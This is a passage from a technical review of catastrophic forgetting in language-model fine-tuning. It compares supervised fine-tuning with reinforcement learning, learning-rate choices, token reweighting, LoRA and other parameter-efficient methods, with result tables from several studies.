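Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at the law by comparing SFT with RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether an answer was right, and they included no penalty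 for moving away from the starting model.

Settings such as the learning rate affect both methods, so the researchers trained dozens of models and drew a trade-off frontier for each method, plotting accuracy on the new task against performance on unrelated tests. Models trained with RL improved on the new task with almost no loss on the unrelated tests, while those trained with SFT lost more as they improved. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses, while in chemistry and tool use most of the loss came as the model approached high accuracy. Using 7- and 14-billion-parameter models for chemistry didn't improve the SFT trade-off. These models started with higher general scores but still lost a lot to reach high accuracy.

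The model had more to learn under SFT in these comparisons, because the mathematics examples came from DeepSeek R1. It had to learn another model's way of writing as well as how to get the right answer. This fits the law, since a new way of writing changes the outputs a great deal.

### A task with many right answers

To test the law more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues chose a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and, when shown a digit, to name any digit that matches it in being odd or even. For a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

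Because many answers are right, the researchers could change how far the outputs moved without changing the task. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. Across about 500 runs per method, each method had its own trade-off frontier. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, the results from all the methods fell on the same curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96.

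They then worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least change to the network's original probabilities. For each picture, they removed the wrong digits from those probabilities and scaled up the rest to add to 1. SFT on labels drawn from the resulting probabilities forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks. In this experiment, SFT forgot more than RL only when its labels were far from what the network already produced.

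Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

| Measure of change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting‖tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖starting) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
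| Summed absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted measure is close to the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, and the researchers even calculated it on the old task. Its poor result suggests that these runs moved the network too far for the quadratic rule to hold. Forward and reverse KL did about equally well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one.

For the language models, the fit was weaker, at R² = 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But that is true of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so it can't rule out some other cause of forgetting that KL doesn't capture.

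### On-policy data or negative examples?

RL differs from SFT in training on the model's own current answers, and usually also in making wrong answers less likely. To find out which of these protects the model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry:

| Source of the answers | Trains only on right answers | Also pushes down wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
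| A fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO, a preference method, behaved like SFT. The advantage therefore came from on-policy data.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on one of three tasks: instruction-following, MMLU exam questions, or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. They then measured the average change on the other tasks, which included two safety tests. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with the gain on the trained task before the slash and the average change on the other tasks after it.

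| Trained task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE is an older RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group. It learned less than GRPO but also forgot little on two of the three tasks, so the group comparison isn't what prevents forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their RL runs, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction-following.

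### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, of which A and B are right. The starting model gives A 45% of the time, B 5%, and the wrong answers C and D the other 50%. If we sample from this model, discard the wrong answers and retrain it to match what is left, the tuned model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Its KL(tuned‖starting) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If we instead fine-tune the starting model with SFT on a textbook that always gives B, the tuned model is also always right, but the KL is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. On-policy training starts from answers the model already gives, while SFT moves it towards whatever answers the examples contain, however unlikely they were under the starting model.

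Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this. When answers are either right or wrong, discarding the wrong ones gives the always-right distribution with the smallest KL(tuned‖starting). They treated RL as repeatedly discarding wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest, and proved that under certain conditions this process converges to the nearest always-right model the network can represent.

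The theorem's conditions are strict. The set of possible models must be an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this. Each refit must also be exact or nearly so, whereas real RL takes small steps, which can change the result. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, if right answer A comes up nine times as often as right answer B, A's score rises nine times as fast. B's share of the right answers then shrinks, but under the theorem it stays at a tenth. The theorem also concerns KL(tuned‖starting), whereas the law uses KL(starting‖tuned).

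In a result that is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the starting model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and trained on the correct ones. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, and its KL was 39.3, compared with 4.1. By the theorem, the training answers come from the nearest always-correct distribution, so SFT should have worked at least as well as RL. The likely reason it didn't is that two passes over a small fixed sample, at a high learning rate, pushed the model well past the distribution that the sample came from. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass, the model forgot little or nothing. Sampling answers once from the starting model is therefore not enough, and they have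 to be updated as the model changes.

### Two directions of KL

SFT and RL can both be described as bringing the model closer to a target distribution. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), where the target is the distribution that the example answers come from. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), with a target in which

probability of an answer ∝ its probability in the starting model × exp(reward / c)

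and c is the weight of the penalty. This target is the starting model with the rewarded answers made more likely.

The usual intuition is that RL should forget more. Minimising KL(target‖model) makes the model cover everything that is common in the target. But a model can keep KL(model‖target) fairly low by concentrating its probability on one of the target's peaks, and the peaks it misses could include an old ability.

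Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show where this reasoning fails. Their target has two bell curves on a line, one for old behaviour, centred at −3 with 75% of the probability, and one for the new task, centred at 3.5. The usual intuition is right when the model is a single bell curve over the old peak. Such a model can reach the new peak only by leaving the old one or stretching between them. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective.

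The result changes if the model begins with two bell curves, one near the old peak and one at 0.5. The RL objective moves the curve at 0.5 to the new task and leaves the other mostly unchanged. The SFT objective, with data only from the new task, reduced the old overlap by 0.12 for the same gain. A lower learning rate avoided this loss, but then the model didn't learn the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two curves, because it already has many ways of responding. RL also caused forgetting when they moved the new task farther from the curve at 0.5. On this account, RL protects old behaviour only if the starting model can already do something close to the new task.

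### What the two-mode model proves

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) formalised this picture as theorems in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. In their setup, the language model assigns probability β to old behaviour and 1 − β to new behaviour. The simplest case assumes that the two never produce the same output and that the language model already does both perfectly, so training can only change β.

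If SFT uses new data alone, the loss is

KL(new‖model) = ln( 1 / (1 − β) )

The training loss is lowest at β = 0, where β is the probability that the model keeps for old behaviour. Any such probability is unavailable for the new data, so training removes all of it, even though the model does the old task perfectly.

For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use a target that gives old behaviour a share α. The loss is

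KL(model‖target) = β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln( (1 − β)/(1 − α) )

and its minimum is at β = α, so the old behaviour survives. The table gives both losses in nats for α = 0.8. It also gives the SFT loss for training data that is 80% old.

| Share of old behaviour, β | SFT, new data only | RL, target 80% old | SFT, data 80% old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
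| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.61 | infinite |

Whether the old behaviour survives depends on the target, not on the direction of KL. Comparing SFT on new data with RL isn't a fair test of the two directions, because only the RL target contains the old behaviour. Given the same target, SFT keeps it too, and the SFT loss rises faster than the RL loss as the old behaviour disappears. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction λ of the SFT data is old, the model's best weight on the old behaviour, β, is exactly λ. Setting α to 0 removes the old behaviour from the RL target. The RL loss is then infinite for every β above 0, so RL would have to remove the old behaviour from the model as well.

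A KL penalty justifies including old behaviour in the RL target, because it makes the target a reweighted copy of the starting model. But in both sets of experiments, RL caused little forgetting even without a penalty, and the two-mode model doesn't explain that. The two-mode model also treats old and new behaviour as rival outputs in a single distribution, whereas most of a language model's old abilities concern other prompts. A model doesn't have to write fewer poems to answer more legal questions. The pressure that drives β to zero therefore applies directly only where old and new behaviour compete on the same prompt, such as when a model could answer a dosing question with a caution or with the dose alone.

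The theory also covers the case where the old behaviour keeps its share but becomes distorted. When the old and new behaviours are bell curves of the same shape with centres δ standard deviations apart, RL's pull on an old curve that is already correct shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at δ = 2, 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8. As in linear regression, new learning does little harm to old behaviour that has almost nothing in common with it.

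These results assume unlimited data, but in practice RL learns from batches, and a batch may contain no examples of a rare behaviour. If old-task samples make up 1% of the total, a batch of 64 has none 53% of the time, and for that step RL behaves as though only the new task existed. Replacing 5% of the samples with old-task ones reduces this to 2%.

### Testing the law on other data

Chen and colleagues also tested the law itself and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They published the details for their two smallest models, each trained on three tasks. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six cases. But they also ran two kinds of SFT, one on a larger model's answers and one on the starting model's own answers. In four of the six cases, the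 SFT version with the larger KL forgot less.

The relationship between KL and forgetting also varied across tasks. A Qwen model trained with SFT on its own MMLU answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and lost none. This may be partly because KL accumulates over the tokens of an answer, so tasks with long answers produce larger values.

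Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learned from documents, which is closer to continued pre-training. They used two collections, one of invented news stories and one of biomedical texts. They compared several kinds of fine-tuning and measured the average KL per token on the training domain. The table gives the correlation between this KL and forgetting.

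| Model and documents | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting than the news, which left less variation to predict. The study therefore found no sign of the tight relationship seen in the digit experiment, but it doesn't refute the law.

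Linear regression suggests why the law might hold within one experiment and fail across several. In the example with two weights and an angle φ between the tasks, training changes the prediction on the new input by c sin φ and the prediction on the old input by c sin φ cos φ. The squared change on the old task is therefore cos²φ times the squared change on the new one. This multiplier is constant for a fixed pair of tasks, so forgetting is exactly proportional to the change in outputs, but for another pair it could be anything from 0 to 1. A developer could then use KL to compare training runs on the same legal dataset, but not to judge whether legal training will cause more forgetting than medical training.

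### Is the law causal?

The digit experiment is the best evidence that output change causes forgetting, because Shenfeld and colleagues intervened. When they chose labels that required less change in the outputs, the network forgot less. They also found that individual training steps with a larger change in KL on digits pointed more in the direction that made the network worse at clothing.

However, changing the labels also changes every other aspect of training, and KL on new prompts can't be the whole cause of forgetting. A model could in principle lose all its French but answer every medical question exactly as before, so its KL on medical prompts would be zero. It could also learn to open every medical answer with a fixed heading, which would produce a large KL but need not damage anything else. KL on the new task is therefore better seen as a symptom of changes to parameters that old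 and new tasks share. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they can't explain the mechanism and that the law remains untested on the largest models.

If the law were causal, penalising KL during SFT should reliably reduce forgetting, but it did so only sometimes in the news experiments of Padmanabhan and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9, and adding a KL penalty kept it at 36.2. The penalty helped Qwen 2.5 7B much less, as its score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, by contrast, a KL penalty on text resembling the old data removed almost all the forgetting. That penalty acts directly on the old behaviour, so it doesn't rely on the law.

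### Forgetting during RL

A model trained with RL can also forget parts of the task it is learning, which a test of general capability would miss. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, point out that RL changes its own training data even when the prompts stay the same. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if the answers in the group are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, the prompts it learns from and the answers it writes both change.

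One experiment tested whether the order of training examples affects forgetting by using the successful answers from RL runs for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. It measured forgetting as the gap between the model's best success rate on each test prompt at any checkpoint and its final rate. The average gap was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. For a small Llama model learning to program, it was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The examples and settings were identical, so the order alone caused the extra forgetting.

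RL itself can cause large losses. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics, its success rate on individual problems peaked at an average of 28.2 points above its starting level, then fell by 17.5, leaving an overall gain of 10.7 points. Replaying earlier successful answers cut the loss to 4.5 points and raised the overall gain to 17.6. A KL penalty didn't reliably stop training from collapsing at high learning rates. It pulls the model towards its starting point, so it can't protect anything the model has learned since.

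### The sharpening tax

RL can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers detect this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, then averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises and pass@128 falls, both to 50%.

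*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns. It compares 14 pre-trained models with their makers' post-trained versions on three benchmarks. On a simulated shopping task, the share of problems that Gemma 4 31B never solved in 128 attempts rose from 12.4% before post-training to 44.0% after it, while the share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%.

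Oh and colleagues' "sharpening tax" measures how much less a post-trained model gains from repeated attempts than its pre-trained version does. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 comparisons. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers also used other kinds of post-training, and the pre-trained models had a special prompt and a more lenient tool-call parser. The researchers therefore also ran RL themselves on a Qwen chat model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the RL method PPO raised the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered the rate with 128 attempts (pass@128) from 76.6% to 55.0%.

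In the idealised theorem, RL doesn't cause this loss, because the model ends up solving every problem that has a right answer in its range, but real RL can reinforce only the successes it samples. KL is also not very sensitive to the loss. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 5% to 0.01%, its pass@128 drops from 99.9% to 1.3%. If we count only success and failure, KL(starting‖tuned) is about 0.26 nats, less than in the earlier example where cautions became less common but still opened half the replies. A low average KL can therefore accompany the loss of many rare abilities.

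### Which abilities suffer?

KL is a single number, so it can't show which abilities a model has lost. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills the model had gained in post-training, which may help identify the lost abilities. The table gives their scores for Qwen 2.5 7B before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories.

| Test | Pre-trained model | Starting model | After fine-tuning |
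|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |

Across seven tests, the correlation between what a model gained in post-training and what it then lost during fine-tuning was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3 8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning returns a model towards its pre-trained behaviour. Qwen3 8B's score on the reasoning puzzles rose from 47.4 to 53.9 after fine-tuning, apparently because post-training had lowered it from 56.5. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the table mathematics ended below its pre-trained level, and the exam score fell although post-training had barely changed it.

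Unlike KL, this pattern is something a developer can use before training. If the model's maker has released the pre-trained version, the developer can compare its scores with the starting model's to see which skills are most at risk, though not how much of each the model will lose.

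## How much do the training settings matter?

A developer controls the settings for fine-tuning a downloaded model, but not how its maker trained it. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, the number that scales each update to the parameters. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier papers found severe forgetting partly because their learning rates were too high. Many used 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lin and colleagues found that models trained at 1 × 10⁻⁶ usually kept far more of their general capability and learned the domain almost as well.

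### The same training at a lower rate

Lin and colleagues chose two datasets on which open models do badly before fine-tuning. MedCalc has about 10,000 training examples, each with a patient note, a clinical calculation to perform (such as a stroke-risk score) and a worked solution. In ESCI, an online shopping dataset, the model reads a search query and a product description and decides whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The researchers trained some models on the ESCI label alone and others on a chain of reasoning followed by the label.

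They measured general capability as the average score on tests of instruction-following, school mathematics and programming, excluding tests on which a starting model was already weak. They kept the checkpoint with the best domain score from each run. The table gives their results for plain SFT on MedCalc, with medical accuracy before the slash and the general score after it.

| Model | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
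|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.6 / 33.4 | 49.5 / 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.8 / 54.3 | 54.8 / 78.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.1 / 26.6 | 55.9 / 67.3 |

On average, the lower rate reduced medical accuracy by 2.4 points but left the general score 31 points higher than the higher rate did. The medical test has about 1,050 questions, so each medical score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Gemma's small medical gain could easily be due to chance, but Qwen2.5's 5.1-point loss is probably real. The higher rate may therefore still be on the trade-off frontier for Qwen2.5, although few developers would give up 29 general points to gain 5.1 medical points.

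The lower rate didn't prevent all forgetting. Averaging the weights of the tuned Gemma model with those of its starting model gave a general score of 76.4, nine points higher than after plain SFT.

A low rate also takes longer to work. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, Gemma reached its best medical score only after about 12 passes through the data. The rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics examples, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, while 5 × 10⁻⁷ limited its performance in mathematics. They acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the rate in advance, so a developer has to try several and test general capability each time. The choice of test matters too, because the higher rates lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense than on tests that require longer answers.

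Aggressive training doesn't explain all forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for both SFT and RL, and SFT's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping existing capabilities were still worse than RL's. A low learning rate is one remedy, but replay may let a developer train at a higher rate without losing as much.

### What smaller steps can prevent

Lin and colleagues explain their results by treating a language model as a compressor. As in the memorisation tests of Morris and colleagues, a text takes fewer bits to store if the model assigns it a higher probability, and the average number of bits is the training loss in different units. In these terms, a model that learns the domain but forgets old data needs fewer bits to store the domain data and more to store the old data.

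To analyse training, they replace each SFT update with a simpler one that moves the model's probabilities part of the way towards those in the domain data:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1−λ) × (target probability)^λ

A step with λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a step with λ = 1 makes it match the target. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1% and the target gives it 99%, a step with λ = 0.1 raises the model's probability to about 2.5%.

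In this simplified model, one step lengthens the code for old data by at most Aλ + Cλ², where A and C are constants. A developer who wants a fixed domain gain needs the steps to add up to roughly the same total whether they are large or small. The Aλ terms therefore also add up to roughly the same total. The λ² terms add up to less when the steps are small, because halving a step quarters its λ² term and only doubles the number of steps. The result is the bound

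rise in code length on old data ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where Δ is the required domain gain and k₁ and k₂ are constants. With invented values of Δ = 0.5 nats, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5, it gives:

| Step size λ | First term | Second term | Bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Close to 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Making the steps five times smaller nearly halves the bound, but no step size brings it below 0.1, because the first term depends only on how much the model has to learn and on k₁. So even in theory, a low learning rate limits the extra damage from large steps but doesn't guarantee protection against the rest of the damage.

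This is an upper limit, so a lower value doesn't prove that a model will forget less. The proof also treats the constants as the same for any number of steps, although they depend on the path training takes. One of them, k₁, is inversely proportional to the smallest KL divergence between the model and the domain data before the last step. The guarantee therefore weakens as the model gets closer to the domain data, which is the purpose of the training. Lin and colleagues don't estimate the constants for a real model, so a developer can't use the bound to predict a result like the 31-point difference on MedCalc.

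### Hard tokens

Most of the tokens in the MedCalc solutions are easy for the starting models, with a median probability close to 1. The few hard ones tend to be domain-specific, such as the factor for converting a dose of one opioid into another. A second theorem concerns these tokens. For a fixed number of steps and a permitted general loss ε, the largest safe step size is proportional to

ε / √s

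where s is the average number of hard tokens in a training example. Reducing s from 25 to 1 would make a step five times as large safe.

Lin and colleagues use this to explain why models trained on ESCI labels alone did about equally well at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, while models trained on reasoning needed the lower rate. The explanation is plausible, but data with few hard tokens can still do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on single-letter answers left two Qwen models unable to hold a conversation.

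The theory also led Lin and colleagues to a method called token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by

w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the model's current probability for the token. This formula comes from choosing weights that favour easy tokens, with a penalty, scaled by τ, for concentrating on too few of them. At τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.25. A token with probability 0.01 would get 0.0001, but the method sets a minimum of 0.01 so that the model can still learn it. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model learns it.

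The choice of τ, which TALR normally sets from the typical loss in each batch, has a large effect. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3 4B reached only 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher learning rate, compared with 58.3% under the normal rule. Lin and colleagues say the fixed value gives hard tokens too little weight. But a smaller τ gives them even less, so this could explain the lower score only if the normal rule usually sets τ above 1. That seems unlikely when most tokens have a probability near 1, and therefore a loss near 0.

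### Does reweighting beat a lower learning rate?

Lin and colleagues compared TALR with several other methods on MedCalc. The table gives averages over the three models, again with medical accuracy first.

| Method | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| FLOW, which reweights whole examples | 46.9 / 69.2 | 55.3 / 45.0 |
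| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 50.6 / 69.7 | 55.5 / 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 / 49.0 | 26.6 / 48.3 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that TALR consistently outperforms the other methods. At the lower learning rate, TALR scores 3.3 points lower than plain SFT on medical performance and 2.5 points higher on general performance, so it is another position on the trade-off frontier. For Qwen3 4B alone, it scores 6.0 points lower on medical performance and 0.4 points higher on general performance.

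TALR does better at the higher learning rate, where it preserves 12 points on the general score but loses 1.7 on the medical score. But plain SFT at the lower rate has almost the same medical score as TALR at the higher rate, and its general score is 19 points higher. A developer should therefore try lowering the learning rate first.

Lin and colleagues found that a KL penalty, another possible remedy, made little difference at any of three learning rates. They gave it a weight of only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might still work.

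### Is LoRA gentler than full fine-tuning?

LoRA may look like the worst method in the table because its learning rate was too low. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, often between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found the same tenfold difference when training a classifier to detect unsafe prompts. If Lin and colleagues ran LoRA at the rates in the table, its medical scores were probably low because the model had hardly begun to learn.

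LoRA's general scores in the table are also suspicious, because Gemma's is 12.41% at both learning rates even though its medical accuracy rose from 22% to 39%. Forgetting is unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places, so an evaluation fault is the more likely cause. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average at the higher rate is 66.2, compared with 43.8 for plain SFT.

Biderman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by searching for the best learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA separately. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using either continued pre-training or instruction tuning, and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and school science. After continued pre-training on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on programming and 54.5% on the general tests. LoRA at rank 256 learned less and forgot less, scoring 22.4% on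 programming and 61.7% on the general tests.

Any method that changes the model less will tend to learn less and forget less, so this pattern doesn't show which method is better. A fairer comparison is how much each method forgets for the same gain, and that depended on the domain. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's programming score and forgot less. In continued pre-training on mathematics, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on the domain test and LoRA reached 20.3%, with almost no difference in forgetting. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so a developer can adjust the rank to balance learning against forgetting.

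*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. This is consistent with *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024), a theoretical study of a toy attention model that found signs of an abrupt change from remembering to forgetting as the low-rank update grows. A low rank doesn't keep the update small, which may be why LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in one of Marek and colleagues' experiments. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA, and recovers about four points of it with a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation.

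### Comparing methods at a single learning rate

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with many methods that train only a small number of parameters, including orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) and PiSSA. OFT multiplies each weight matrix by a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts from the largest components of the original matrix. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5 7B, which had only been pre-trained. The mathematics score is before the slash and the general capability score is after it.

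| Method | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.3 / 47.0 | 35.3 / 47.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6 / 34.2 | 47.6 / 48.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 / 39.2 | 46.9 / 48.3 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 46.9 / 44.4 | 47.9 / 48.9 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 44.5 / 24.8 | not tested |

OFT has the best balance under SFT, while the methods are nearly equal under RL. Huang and colleagues attribute OFT's advantage to rotations preserving the structure of the original weights. But OFT's general score fell to 37.0 when they used larger blocks, which give it more parameters to train. LoRA did much worse with Llama 3.2 3B on medical data, where it lost 25 general points, almost as many as full fine-tuning, and its medical score fell by 3.1 points.

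The learning rates make these results hard to interpret. For SFT, Huang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every other method, and they ran each method once. Their rate for full fine-tuning was ten times the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw large losses in general capability. It was also 50 times the rate Huang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning with RL, so some of the difference between SFT and RL may come from the learning rate.

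Using the same rate for all the smaller methods can also distort their ranking. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for LoRA and nine of its variants, and the methods' best scores on the new task differed by only 1–2%. In one experiment, PiSSA needed a rate about ten times lower than ordinary LoRA. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which was much larger for PiSSA. By a classical result, the best rate is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue. PiSSA may therefore have done poorly in the study by Huang and colleagues because the rate was too high for it. Lee and colleagues didn't measure forgetting, so it's unknown whether OFT would keep its advantage if each method had its own best rate.

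Huang and colleagues also found that SFT tends to move a model's weights too far from their starting values. Moving the finished model's weights part of the way back often restored general capability and kept much of the domain gain. Stopping training early didn't give the same balance.

### Which parts of the network to train

Developers can also choose which of the model's matrices to update. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained each of these pairs, and the MLP layers, separately in Qwen2.5 0.5B. In some runs the model learned to predict the output of short programs, and in others it learned 15,000 new facts.

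| Part trained | Accuracy on program outputs | Known facts kept after learning programs | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value and output | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

Training the query and key matrices taught the model as much about programs as training the value and output matrices did, and preserved twice as many of the facts it already knew. Training the whole model preserved only 4.6% of those facts. But the query and key matrices could store almost no new facts, so the best choice depends on what the model has to learn. Training the query and key matrices might suit a law firm that wants a model to follow a drafting procedure, but not one that wants it to memorise case law.

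Another experiment suggests that some of the lost facts were still in the model. Peng and colleagues filled a small model with random sequences, then taught it a procedure for searching a graph. When they trained only the value and output matrices, the model kept 19% of the stored information. When they also mixed 1% of the old sequences into training, it kept 76%. The replayed sequences contained no information about the other 99%, so they must have preserved the model's access to what it had stored. When they trained the MLP layers instead, the same replay raised retention only from 28% to 56%, which fits other evidence in the study that these layers hold most of the stored information.

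### Settings from pre-training

Some settings that affect fine-tuning are fixed before the developer receives the model. One is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of pre-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On reasoning tasks, the best results after fine-tuning came from a value of 1.0 for models pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pre-trained on 140, compared with the usual 0.1.

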